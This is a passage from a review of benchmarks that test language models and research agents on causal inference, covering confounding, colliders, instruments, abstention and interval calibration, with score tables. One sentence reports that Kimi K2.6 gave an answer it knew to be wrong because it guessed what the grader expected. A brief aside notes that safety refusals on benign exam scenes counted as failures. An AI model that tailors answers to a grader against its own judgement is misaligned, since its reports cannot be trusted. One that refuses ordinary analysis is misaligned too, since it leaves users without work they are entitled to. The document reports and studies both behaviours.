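3. They run the equations many times with fresh random noise and save the results as a table of records.
4. They compute the true effect from the same equations by setting the treatment by hand.
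5. They hide the equations and give the model the table, usually with a description in words.
6. They ask a causal question and compare the reply with the result of step 4.

A wrong answer can also show which mistake the model made. In a simulated version of the example where doctors gave a drug mostly to young patients, a model that reports an effect of −10 points has presumably adjusted for age, and one that reports +20 has compared the pooled groups.

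Designers can also hide a variable so that the effect can't be determined from the remaining data. An algorithm can check the graph for this, and if it confirms this, the correct answer is to abstain. Du and colleagues classify two earlier tests, CLadder and Corr2Cause, as symbolic only because they pose causal questions without a table of data.

### Rubric scores, with and without hints

CausalPitfalls, the set of test questions that Du and colleagues introduced with the drug-and-age case, covers 15 known sources of error, such as Simpson's paradox and Berkson's bias. Each has five simulated datasets and five versions of one question, for 75 questions in all. The versions differ in how much help they give. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The middle version tells the model only to account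 for relevant confounders, and the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Ten language models answered under two conditions. In direct prompting, they read the raw data and replied without running any code. In code-assisted prompting, they saw the column names and ten sample rows, wrote a Python analysis, and interpreted its output. The models got only one pass at the analysis, so they did much less than a research agent does.

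Another model, GPT-4o, marked the replies against a rubric. To check its marks, three doctoral students in statistics graded 150 of them. Their average mark differed from GPT-4o's by 11% of the maximum score, and by 8% in the category that covers confounding and selection. That seems close enough for averages over many replies, but less so for judging a single reply.

The table gives the two challenges in that category separately, as a percentage of the available points.

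| Model | Simpson's paradox, direct | Simpson's paradox, with code | Selection bias, direct | Selection bias, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 47 | 76 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 62 | 9 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 37 | 59 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 47 | 7 | 18 |
| Mistral-7b | 27 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | 31 | 41 | 11 | 17 |

OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 41% for the whole category under direct prompting and 62% with code. All ten models scored lower on selection bias than on Simpson's paradox in both conditions. Colliders may be harder for the models, but the rubric for selection bias is also more demanding. For full credit, a reply had to describe the collider, state that the two diseases are independent, propose a valid correction such as weighting by the chance of admission, and conclude that no true association remains. A model that correctly dismissed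 the association but proposed no correction lost points.

Some of the lost points reflect coding errors rather than causal ones. Mistral-7b, a small model, did worse with code because its code often failed to run. When the researchers gave it one chance to fix each failure, its average over all the challenges rose from 8% to 18%.

Scores fell steeply as the hints disappeared. Over all 15 challenges, o4-mini went from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest under direct prompting, and from 57% to 33% with code. GPT-4.1 with code went from 58% to 20%. This matters for research agents because real research questions usually resemble the hardest versions, where nobody points out the confounder. But the fall probably overstates the loss of causal judgement. The easiest version of the Simpson's question explicitly asks for adjusted rates with confidence intervals and the hardest does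 not, so a model could lose points for omissions without drawing a wrong conclusion.

Du and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether models used the data at all. They simulated 200 people whose consumption of a drink affected their health, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. There were four cases: the drink was named either HealthPlus or UltraSugar, and the data showed it to be either beneficial or harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, the same score it would have had without the data.

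Models can also invoke Simpson's paradox where it doesn't apply. Du and colleagues gave models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the funder favoured men. All the models they tested either attributed the raw gap in success rates to gender bias or invoked Simpson's paradox. In their analysis, the researchers found that women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields and that the differences within fields were consistent with chance.

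These percentages are shares of rubric points earned, not error rates. A score of 62% is compatible with many different shares of wrong conclusions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents that do research now.

### An exam that includes unanswerable questions

The more current evidence comes from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which tested twelve agents on two exams, three times each. Every task belongs to a "scene" with a story, a hidden structural causal model and, for many tasks, data files. A language model wrote the stories, and an automatic check sent back any draft that omitted or reversed an arrow in the causal graph. The agents worked in a sealed computing environment without internet access, with no limit on the number of commands they could run.

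The realistic exam has 100 tasks, and its mix of tasks partly follows collections of real studies and existing test questions. The hard exam has 200 tasks and concentrates on identification and effect estimation. In many scenes, the agent gets several noisy measurements of an important variable, and only a small set of records also contains the true values. In the hardest tier, that set is 4% of the records.

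Part of each exam has exact right-or-wrong answers. On the realistic exam, this part has 34 tasks, and the agent should abstain in 16 of them because the data and the graph do not determine the effect. On the hard exam, it has 97 tasks, and the agent should abstain in 56. The table shows pass rates for seven of the twelve agents. "Answers" covers replies to answerable questions. "Abstention" covers unanswerable questions and any answerable ones that the agent wrongly declined.

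| Agent | Realistic, overall | Answers | Abstention | Hard, overall | Answers | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 96 | 96 | 90 | 78 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 100 | 60 | 65 | 79 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 89 | 73 | 69 | 64 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 | 96 | 59 | 65 | 88 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74 | 98 | 48 | 84 | 85 | 83 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 83 | 52 | 85 | 87 | 84 |
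| Gemma 4 26B | 59 | 89 | 29 | 47 | 70 | 35 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of these tasks on the realistic exam and 90% on the hard one. The other eleven agents ranged from 59% to 81% and from 47% to 85%. (Claude Fable 5.1's low score on the realistic exam partly reflects safety refusals, which counted as failures. For the hard exam, the researchers first removed scenes that had triggered a refusal.)

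On the realistic exam, most agents were nearly perfect when an answer existed, but they differed in whether they noticed when none did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 98% of its answers right, yet it gave an answer in about half of the cases where it should have abstained. An agent like that would score very well on a test with only answerable questions.

An overall pass rate therefore also depends heavily on the share of questions that have no answer. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time when an answer exists and 48% of the time when none does. It would get 93% right on a test where one question in ten is unanswerable, and 58% right where four in five are. In the collections of real studies that Leban and colleagues consulted, 99.6% are identifiable, but people publish and collect studies that have answers, so we can't infer from this figure how often an agent at work will meet a question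 that has none.

### Claiming more than the graph supports

Across both exams, 59% of the wrong answers of this kind were false claims that an effect was identifiable. Another 19% were refusals to answer a question that had an answer, and 17% had the wrong sign. Of the 796 false claims of identifiability, 745 were about graphs that contained an instrument or something resembling one.

An instrument is a variable that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability influences both irrigation and erosion but was not recorded, so no adjustment set is available. Most agents wrongly concluded that they could use the subsidy as an instrument to compute irrigation's average effect over all farmers. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the error.

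Say a lottery decides who gets the subsidy. Of all farmers, 20% irrigate regardless, 30% irrigate only if they get the subsidy, and 50% never irrigate. Then 50% of subsidised farmers irrigate, compared with 20% of the rest. If erosion is 1.2 tons higher on average among the subsidised, the 30% who responded to the subsidy must account for all of the difference, so irrigation adds 1.2 ÷ 0.3 = 4 tons on their land. The average over all farmers is

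0.2 × a + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × n,

where a is the effect for those who always irrigate and n the effect for those who never do. The records contain no always-irrigating farmer without irrigation and no never-irrigating farmer with it, so they can't show a or n. If both equal 4, the average effect is 4 tons. If both are zero, it is 1.2 tons, and the records would look exactly the same.

The agents reached the wrong answer for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a linear relationship that is not in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument gives the effect only for those who respond to it, but gave a different answer because it guessed that the exam's grader would expect the usual textbook reply. An auditor who read only the final answer would think Kimi K2.6 had not understood this limit.

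A working economist might well use the subsidy, assume that irrigation has the same effect everywhere, and publish the estimate of 4 tons. If the paper states that assumption, readers can judge it for themselves. The exam marks the claim as wrong because nothing in the story supports the assumption, which is a stricter standard than many journals apply. An audit should probably check whether the paper states whose effect it has estimated.

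The opposite error, declining an answerable question, clustered in "front-door" graphs. Here an unrecorded variable affects both treatment X and outcome Y, but X works only through a recorded mediator M that the hidden variable does not touch. Adjusting for a mediator in the ordinary way would hide the effect, as in the blood-pressure example. Used differently, the mediator rescues the analysis:

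P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(M = m | X = x) · Σ_x′ P(Y | M = m, X = x′) · P(X = x′)

The first factor is the effect of X on M, which is unconfounded. The inner sum is the effect of M on Y, where holding X fixed blocks the only back-door path. Multiplying the two and summing over the values of M gives the effect of X on Y without data on the hidden variable. On the hard exam's 30 front-door tasks, the average pass rate was 41%, ranging from 4% for Gemma 4 26B to 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Typically the agent noticed an unrecorded common cause and stopped without estimating the effect. An audit that looks only for false claims would miss this error because the agent made no claim about the effect.

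### Confounders, colliders and forbidden controls

The agents had little trouble with ordinary confounding. In scenes built on a plain confounder, their average pass rate was about 95% on both exams. Only 14 of the 10,800 graded answers failed because the agent named a wrong adjustment set. But that count covers only tasks that asked for such a set, and an agent could still adjust for the wrong variables when estimating an effect. Leban and colleagues therefore checked the first causal plan that eight of the agents stated in their logs. The plan suited the graph in 94% of 941 failed effect estimates, so most of these failures came later, in the statistics.

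The results on colliders are reassuring, but they come from few tasks. The realistic exam has two tasks on whether conditioning on a named collider creates an association. Ten of the twelve agents passed the right-or-wrong part every time, and the other two, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 35B, passed it 83% of the time. In seven more tasks on biased adjustment, agents had to say either whether a given strategy suffers from collider bias or which variables an analysis must not adjust for. Every agent passed the yes-or-no questions on collider bias. When the variables to avoid formed a definite list, every agent's typical answer was perfect.

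When agents failed these tasks, the cause was again identification. In some scenes, the correct answer to "which variables must you not adjust for?" is that the effect is not identifiable. On the realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra gave that answer every time, GPT-5.5 in 78% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% each, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 never. Results on the hard exam were similar, with 100% for Astra, 72% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for Kimi K3. The realistic exam has only three such tasks and the hard exam six, so the individual percentages deserve little weight.

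One selection problem is built into the data files. The designers chose the records that contain true values to spread evenly over the range of every noisily measured variable, rather than at random. An even spread helps an agent learn how the measurements relate to the truth. But when the treatment and the outcome are both among those variables, the choice of records depends on both, which weakens the association between them. In the exam scenes, correlations in these records fell to between a quarter and a third of their true size. An agent that uses only this small, clean file will therefore underestimate the effect. It should use the file only to calibrate the measurements, then estimate the effect from the full data. Human analysts can make the same mistake whenever a large, messy dataset comes with a small validated subsample.

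### Estimates that are close and intervals that are too narrow

When an agent has to give a number, it can choose a sound method and still be overconfident. Leban and colleagues scored 95% intervals with a rule that adds a penalty to the interval's width if it misses the truth:

score = (upper − lower) + 40 × (distance by which the interval misses the true effect)

A lower score is better. If the true effect is 2, an interval from 1 to 3 scores 2, which is its width. An interval from 2.1 to 2.3 is ten times narrower but misses by 0.1, so it scores 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.2. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by the interval's intended error rate of 5%. With this factor, an agent scores best on average by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

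The agents' 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both exams. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the true effect but the interval was too narrow. Interval coverage was the weakest area for every agent, and because of it GPT-6 Astra came fourth on the hard exam's combined score despite having the best pass rate. This matters for causal conclusions because an interval that is too narrow can exclude zero when one of the correct width would not.

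Rerunning an agent exposed only some of its failures. When an agent failed a task at least once because of a reasoning error, it failed all three runs 36% of the time, compared with 52% for errors in the statistical work. In one hard scene, every model gave the same shrunken estimate on every run, so neither rerunning an agent nor comparing models would have revealed the error.

In a different scene, rerunning the analysis did reveal a problem. The true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, then 0.20, then 0.82. The confounder almost completely determined who got the treatment: everyone in the lower half of its range was treated, and nobody in the top tenth was. There were hardly any comparable treated and untreated cases, so the estimate depended on which curve the agent chose on each run to extend across the gap. A human team with one submission would have reported one of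 these numbers, probably with a narrow interval.

### Models and people on the same collider

Neither exam includes human test-takers. A set of questions that psychologists gave to 48 New York University undergraduates in 2017 allows a direct comparison. The students read that two independent causes, C₁ and C₂, can each produce an effect E. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each lead to high social mobility. The students then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely one variable was, given the others.

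Two patterns in the answers matter for collider errors. The first is explaining away, which means that when the effect is known to be present, learning that one cause is present should make the other less likely. Explaining away also accounts for the false link between the two diseases in the hospital example. The second is independence, which means that when nothing is known about the effect, learning about one cause should not change the estimate for the other.

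The students did poorly on both. On average, they lowered their estimate of one cause by only about 10 points after learning of the other, and they treated the causes as related despite being told otherwise. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, put the same questions to four older models. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, and Claude 3 Opus also did so more than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly judged that one cause made the other more likely, and they violated independence more than the students did.

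Models did better in a later, larger comparison. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models and found that most explained away more strongly than the students and treated the causes as independent. They also replaced the variable names with random strings and padded the questions with irrelevant text. The padding weakened explaining away in many models, and asking the model to reason step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed under any of these conditions.

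It would be too quick to conclude that the models reason better than people. The questions never say how common or how strong the causes are, so no single number is correct. The standard formula for independent causes is

P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If the causes always work and nothing else does (m = 1, b = 0), explaining away should be 50 points, because the first cause is certain when the second is absent and has a 50% chance when it is present. If each cause works half the time and b is 0.3, the two figures are 68% and 56%, and explaining away should be only 12 points. That is close to what the students gave. No choice of strengths excuses their violation of independence, but their weak explaining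 away might partly reflect a belief that other things also affect social mobility. Their answer slider also started at 50, which could have pulled their estimates towards the middle.

Dettki and colleagues fitted this formula to the 2026 answers and found that most models gave less weight to unmentioned causes than people do. This may help on an exam that describes the whole graph, but it could be a handicap in research, because an unrecorded confounder is an unmentioned cause. The prompts didn't say whether to consider other causes, so the finding is at most a hint about how a model would behave with real data.

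### What a simulated test leaves out

Agents drew the graph exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts at the *CausalDS* tasks that asked them to draw it from the story. The researchers rightly take this as evidence that the stories are clear. It also means that these pass rates measure what agents do once they have the correct graph. A real dataset doesn't come with a paragraph stating that permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, so the agent has to think of permeability on its own, decide which way the arrows point, and find out whether anyone measured it. An agent could pass 96% of the tasks and still publish the false gain of 20 points because it never asked how doctors chose their patients.

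The simulated colliders are easier to spot than many real ones for a similar reason. CausalPitfalls provides a column for hospital admission and *CausalDS* names the collider in the question, but the dental insurance database had no column marking inclusion in it. An agent that handles every named collider correctly might still miss one that arises only from how the dataset was assembled.

The exams also make abstention unusually easy, since the instructions list it as a permitted answer. A manager who asks an agent for the effect of a price change rarely adds that "it can't be determined" would be acceptable. Each task has one question and one submission, and the agent gains nothing from a striking result, so it has little opportunity or reason to select among results.

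These differences suggest that agents would make more causal errors in real projects than on the realistic exam. But real projects can also be easier in some ways, because the hard exam has, by design, many unanswerable questions and severe measurement noise, and an agent at work can sometimes ask a colleague or collect better data. Other tests include some of what the exam lacks. Some use real studies and grade the choice of research design separately from the calculation, and others place the agent in a simulated world where it can intervene to find the causal graph.

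## Tests against the research designs of published studies

Published studies provide real data and a research design that trained people chose, but the true effect is unknown. Tests built on these studies treat the published design as the correct answer and count departures from it as errors. These tests are more realistic than simulations, but their error rates are harder to interpret.

The most detailed of these tests is CausalReasoningBenchmark, which has 174 questions on 139 real datasets. The questions come from 73 peer-reviewed papers in political science and three textbooks on causal inference. One question asks how voting in a November 2007 municipal election affected voting in a January 2008 primary. Habitual voters turn out for both, so a plain comparison of people who did and didn't vote in November would be badly confounded. But the households that received a mailing encouraging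 them to vote had been chosen at random. The reference design uses the mailing as an instrument to estimate the effect for people whose November turnout the mailing changed.

### How the scoring works

For each question, the model receives a description of the columns and the data file. It returns an estimate with a standard error, the code that produced them, and a form describing the design. The form names the strategy, the causal quantity, the treatment, the outcome and the controls, plus any details the strategy needs, such as the instrument. Apart from one randomised trial, every question uses one of four strategies:

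- Adjustment for recorded variables, which the benchmark calls conditional exogeneity, assumes that no confounding remains once the analysis holds those variables fixed.
- Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, so that constant differences between the groups cancel.
- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a threshold, such as candidates who barely won and candidates who barely lost.
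- Instrumental variables use something like the mailing, or the irrigation subsidy in the simulated exam.

The benchmark doesn't require an exact match on controls. Each question has a minimal adjustment set M, which the analysis must include, and a set B of bad controls that come after the treatment. The model's set C passes if

M ⊆ C and C ∩ B = ∅,

so extra harmless controls cost nothing. This seems fair, but B covers only consequences of the treatment. A collider that predates the treatment, like last year's hospital admission in the M-bias example, could slip through. The test also says almost nothing about selection errors that happen before the data file exists, because every model receives the same finished file.

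### What GPT-5.3 got wrong

The benchmark's designers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 with access to Python. A full design counts as right only if every field on the form is right. (These figures come from the current version of the benchmark and differ from those first reported.)

| Strategy in the reference design | Questions | Strategy right | Full design right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
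| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21.0% |
| Adjustment for recorded variables | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4.0% |
| Instrumental variables | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50.1% |
| Randomised trial | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 174 | 81% | 38% | 13.5% |

On this test, the model failed to adjust for a confounder in 42 questions (24%), about four times as often as it adjusted for a consequence of the treatment (10 questions, 6%).

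Two of the omissions come from a study of whether gender quotas in parliaments change public spending on health. The model chose difference-in-differences, the paper's method, but listed no control variables. The reference design adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country, including its trade and the aid it received. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of country characteristics that stay constant, but aid can change, and a country receiving more of it might both adopt a quota and spend more on health.

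In another question, the model missed the source of unconfounded variation. The question came from a study of whether growing up with sisters affects men's views on gender roles. Parents influence the mix of siblings, for instance by having more children until they get a boy, and may also pass on their views. The study therefore used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, since it is close to random. GPT-5.3 picked the right treatment and outcome but named no instrument and treated the share of sisters as unconfounded after adjustment.

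### Twenty-four questions about one dataset

GPT-5.3 chose the wrong strategy 33 times, and in 24 of those cases it mistook an observational study for a randomised trial. All 24 questions use data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), which examined whether specialist home visits improve children's cognitive scores. The reference design adjusts for 25 characteristics, such as birth weight and the mother's education, but GPT-5.3 made no adjustments.

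The mistake is understandable, because the programme was a randomised trial. The version that researchers use to test methods has 747 patients with real characteristics and artificial outcomes (Diefenbach, Tanon et al., 2024, *IHDP dataset*). But the statistician Jennifer Hill, who created this version, removed a non-random part of the treated group so that the two groups would no longer be comparable. The benchmark's designers think the word "assignment" in the questions misled the model. Memorisation is another possible cause, since training text about the programme probably described it as a trial. Either way, the 24 errors look like one mistake repeated, on a dataset that supplies at least 14% of the questions.

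Misreading studies as trials accounts for between 16 and 20 of the 42 omissions. The model misread 24 of the 28 failed questions in the adjustment group this way, but the breakdown by strategy shows control errors in only 71% of the 28, or 20 questions. Up to four of those 20 could be questions the model did not misread as trials. The other 22 to 26 omissions are spread over the remaining 150 questions, a rate of 15% to 17%.

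Leaving out the 24 IHDP questions would raise the share of correct strategies from 81% to 94%, but the share of fully correct designs only from 38% to 44%. Mistakes about the type of study therefore occur mostly in the IHDP questions, while mistakes in the details are common in the other questions too.

Many of those details have little to do with bias. In 28 of the 44 regression-discontinuity questions, the model chose the right strategy but called the result a "local average treatment effect", which strictly means the effect on people who respond to an instrument. The reference label was "conditional average treatment effect", here meaning the effect for cases at the threshold. Many economists use the first term loosely for the second. If the label was the only mistake in all 28, accepting it would raise the share of fully correct designs from 38% to 54%. The real gain would probably be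 smaller, because 45% of the failed questions had more than one type of error.

### Why a wrong design can give a nearly right estimate

GPT-5.3's estimates look much better than its designs. In 83% of questions, its estimate fell inside the reference's confidence interval. In 21%, only one of the two estimates was significant, and in two questions (about 1%) both were significant but in opposite directions. GPT-5.3's error rate therefore ranges from 1% to 62%, depending on the measure.

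The 83% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the model and the reference analysed the same file. Two independent, unbiased studies of equal precision would agree that often even with different samples. Sampling error can't explain the 29 misses here, so they must come from different analysis choices or different units.

The estimates that did land close don't show that the designs behind them were sound. In a simple linear analysis, leaving out one confounder produces an error of

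bias = (confounder's effect on the outcome) × (difference in its average between treated and untreated cases).

In the drug-and-age example, leaving out age shifted the estimate by 30 points. If 52% of the treated and 48% of the untreated had been young, instead of 80% and 20%, the shift would have been only 2 points, though the design would have been just as wrong. Something similar probably happened with the IHDP questions. Half of the 40 adjustment questions had errors of about 4% or less, but only 16 were free of the misreading, so at least four of the misread questions must have had errors that small.

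There are also more mundane reasons. The calculation doesn't use the name of the causal quantity. The code may adjust for something that the form leaves out. The scoring program can also multiply the model's estimate by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and keep whichever version is closest to the reference. This option corrects for a model writing 5 for five percentage points when the reference value is 0.05, but it would also hide a real hundredfold overstatement of the effect.

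### Choosing a method, with and without data

*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) tested seven models on every step from choosing a method to interpreting the result. Its 300-odd questions come from published research, textbook examples and simulations, which allows a comparison between tidy and untidy data. GPT-5-mini's average score for choosing the right method was 82 out of 100 on both the textbook and the simulated questions, but 54 on real studies. Asking this model to reason step by step, or to work through code, lowered its score on the real studies from 61 to between 50 and 54.

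Controls were again a weak point. On real studies, four OpenAI models named the right outcome 93% to 95% of the time and the right treatment 78% to 84%, but their accuracy on controls was only 49% to 55%. They often defaulted to ordinary regression, which can't adjust for unrecorded confounders, where the paper had used another method. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that works through a decision tree of methods and checks their assumptions before computing anything. The agent had the best average score on these questions across model families, although some individual models did well with other prompts.

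*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can propose a study from a description of a policy, its institutional setting and the aim of the research, without any data. The benchmark covers 744 published studies, and the main results are for 74 papers from 2025, held back because the models were less likely to have seen them in training. On a rubric that awards partial credit, GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 0.578 out of 1 overall, 0.652 for its controls and 0.493 for the type of model it proposed.

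Of the 74 papers in the test, 42 used difference-in-differences, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right 57% of the time. No model did that well on its own. But the models had only a description to work from, and a policy that one team studied with difference-in-differences might also suit another method.

Shi and colleagues then built a team of agents that proposed a design, simulated data for it, ran the code and criticised the result. Overall scores rose for all twelve models they tried, but the score for controls fell for seven, rose for four and stayed the same for one. The researchers suspect that having to produce working code led the agents to choose small, easily tested specifications. If so, a system can get better at producing complete studies while considering fewer confounders.

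### Picking confounders in the Coronary Drug Project

An older test looked only at whether models can tell a confounder from other variables. The Coronary Drug Project, a large trial active between 1965 and 1985, tested drugs for men who had already had a heart attack. In its placebo group, men who took their pills as instructed died less often than men who didn't. A placebo has no active ingredient, so nearly all of that gap must be confounding. The gap was 13.1 percentage points before adjustment, 9.4 after the original investigators adjusted for the confounders they had chosen, and 2.5 after later researchers improved both the choice of confounders and the methods.

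Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, took 172 candidate variables from this research, including 60 that no expert team had selected. They asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each variable without naming the trial. They either asked directly whether it was a confounder or asked, in separate questions, about its relation to taking the medication and to death.

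With the two separate questions, Claude labelled 80% to 86% of the expert-selected variables as confounders, but also 65% to 74% of those the experts had rejected. If half of the candidates on a list were real confounders, the midpoints of these ranges imply that about 54% of the variables Claude labelled as confounders would be real ones, compared with 50% if it chose at random. The scoring rule probably made this worse, because it counted a variable as a confounder even when Claude classed its links with treatment and death as statistical and not causal.

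The answers were also unstable. Changing only the order of the multiple-choice options altered the classification of 37% of variables for Claude and 66% for GPT-4o. Huntington-Klein and Murray point out that they can't prove the experts were right wherever a model disagreed. But if a model's classifications were more accurate than the experts', they would be unlikely to change when "not sure" moved to the top of the list.

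They released their code, but there appears to be no published repeat of the test on newer models. The nearest evidence is from a different task. *SurroPilot* (2026), a tool for analysing clinical trials, found that GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4 recovered 91% and 88% of the covariates that experts had chosen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also recovered most of the expert-chosen variables, so judging a model also requires knowing the share of rejected variables that it wrongly accepts. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could suggest reasonable unmeasured confounders for published medical studies. These suggestions give an auditor candidates to check, but the result doesn't show that the models would find the important confounder.

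### One reference answer, several defensible designs

All of these scores depend on the reference being right and being the only right answer, and neither is safe to assume. Reviewers found possible design biases in a quarter to nearly all of the papers by human researchers they examined, depending on the journals and the checklist. If 10% of a benchmark's references were flawed, a model that always chose a sound design would score at most 90%, while one that copied the field's usual designs, including the flawed ones, could score 100%.

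A sample question from *CauSciBench* shows how this can happen. It asks how education affects earnings, using David Card's 1993 study, in which growing up near a college serves as an instrument. The reference answer is 0.132, roughly a 13% gain in earnings per year of schooling, with a standard error of 0.049. Acharya and colleagues count an estimate as accurate if it lies within 5% of the reference, which here means between 0.125 and 0.139. Card's ordinary regression estimate of about 0.07 would fail, although it lies inside the reference's 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.23. The instrument is also open to dispute, because families who care about education may choose to live near colleges.

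The scorer will also penalise a model for leaving out a bad control if the reference includes it. One such control in the dataset is work experience, which researchers using this survey compute as age minus years of schooling minus six. Experience is therefore a consequence of education, but economists routinely adjust for it.

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra et al., 2026) measured how much a score can depend on treating one design as correct. Nine models wrote designs for 23 published studies before seeing any data, and AI agents compared the designs with references. The table shows how the results for the 187 scored designs changed under different scoring rules.

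| Scoring rule | Designs with no critical mismatch |
|---|---|
| Every mismatch with the reference counts | 23 (12%) |
| Ignoring conventions for statistical inference, such as standard errors | 55 (29%) |
| Also ignoring mismatches that the model's briefing could not settle | 140 (75%) |

The designs did not change. Zhang and colleagues made the last correction after seeing the verdicts, though they applied it to all models alike, and they draw no conclusion from the 75%. Nobody seems to have reviewed the 38% from CausalReasoningBenchmark in a similar way. CausalReasoningBenchmark acknowledges that some questions may have several defensible answers, so part of the remaining 62% is probably legitimate disagreement. But even after the generous review by Zhang and colleagues, 47 of the 187 designs contained a mistake that the model's briefing should have prevented, such as misreading the stated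 causal quantity or breaking a sample rule.

The choice of design did affect the estimates. Zhang and colleagues built simulated datasets to match the 23 studies and had the models carry out their own designs, then the reference designs. The share of attempts that recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error rose from 15.0% with the models' designs to 51.5% with the reference designs. Most of the remaining failures were programs that didn't run. Where the code ran under both designs, the share rose from 36% to 98.5%. The reference designs came with instructions on details such as units and standard errors, so design alone didn't produce the whole gain.

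Agents based on Claude drafted these references, and the two Claude models did best when using them. On two later studies, for which the researchers fixed all the rules in advance, only the Claude models gained anything. The Claude models may have been stronger, or they may have shared habits with those agents.

A published result can be fragile even when its design is defensible. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate the main claims of 324 papers under every combination of reasonable analysis choices. The papers reuse 13 natural experiments, which are outside events (such as new trading rules) that affect some firms and not others. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates that reported an effect in a particular direction. On average, 68% of the alternative analyses kept the published direction, but only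 25% were also statistically significant (p < 0.10). For 16% of the claims, a single analysis choice decided whether the result held.

This doesn't mean that most of the papers are wrong, because a real effect can lose significance when an alternative analysis adds noise, and the agents had to rebuild the data for all but a few papers. They reproduced results far more often when they could find the original data or code. But a benchmark that treats one published estimate as the correct answer is relying on one of many widely varying estimates. The agents also rejected some of the papers' choices as invalid, including a standard difference-in-differences regression for treatments that start at different dates. That regression can use places already treated as the comparison for places treated later, which biases the result if the effect grows over time. A model would be right to depart from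 the published method by avoiding that regression.

### When the model has read the paper

A model trained on a study may reproduce its design from memory. Removing the method's name from the question doesn't prevent this, because the variables and setting can identify a well-known paper. GPT-5.3's training data probably includes many of the political science papers in CausalReasoningBenchmark, and the textbook datasets appear in many tutorials. The model's 38% score could therefore overstate how well it would design a new study, even if strict scoring lowers that score.

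Shi and colleagues' use of papers from 2025 only partly guards against testing a model on studies from its training data. A later model may have been trained on those papers, and an earlier one may have been trained on working paper versions, which can circulate for years before journal publication. Keeping a test clean this way requires a steady supply of new studies.

Remembering a study doesn't guarantee a good answer. Huntington-Klein and Murray chose the Coronary Drug Project because they wanted material the models had read, and they checked that GPT-4o and Claude could recall the confounding in its placebo group. The models still couldn't reliably distinguish confounders from other variables. On the IHDP questions, remembering the original trial may have led GPT-5.3 to choose the wrong design.

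A model that has only memorised the literature can still be useful to a scientist. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that most studies combine familiar variables with new ones, and that such a model could fill in the links among the familiar ones.

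## Tests in which the AI chooses its own experiments

In every test so far, the agent worked from data or descriptions that someone else had prepared. Many research agents can also run experiments, which lets them remove confounding that no analysis of existing data could fix.

If an agent could decide by coin toss who gets the drug that doctors gave mostly to young patients, each group of 500 would have about 250 young and 250 old patients. In the treated group, 80% of the young and 30% of the old would recover, or 275 people (55%). In the untreated group, 90% of the young and 40% of the old would recover, or 325 people (65%). Comparing the two recovery rates would show that the drug lowers recovery by 10 percentage points, which is its true effect, and the agent wouldn't need to know anyone's age. Because the coin toss would decide who is treated instead of the doctors, it would also remove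 confounding by the severity of the disease, even if nobody had recorded severity.

### How an experiment can still mislead

An experiment removes confounding only for the variable that the agent sets. Suppose an agent randomly varies how often greenhouse plants get water, and also notices that the plants with the warmest leaves yield least. The experiment shows how watering affects yield, but the link between leaf temperature and yield is still only a correlation, which the age of the plants might explain. An agent that tests the wrong variable can therefore still draw its main conclusion from confounded data.

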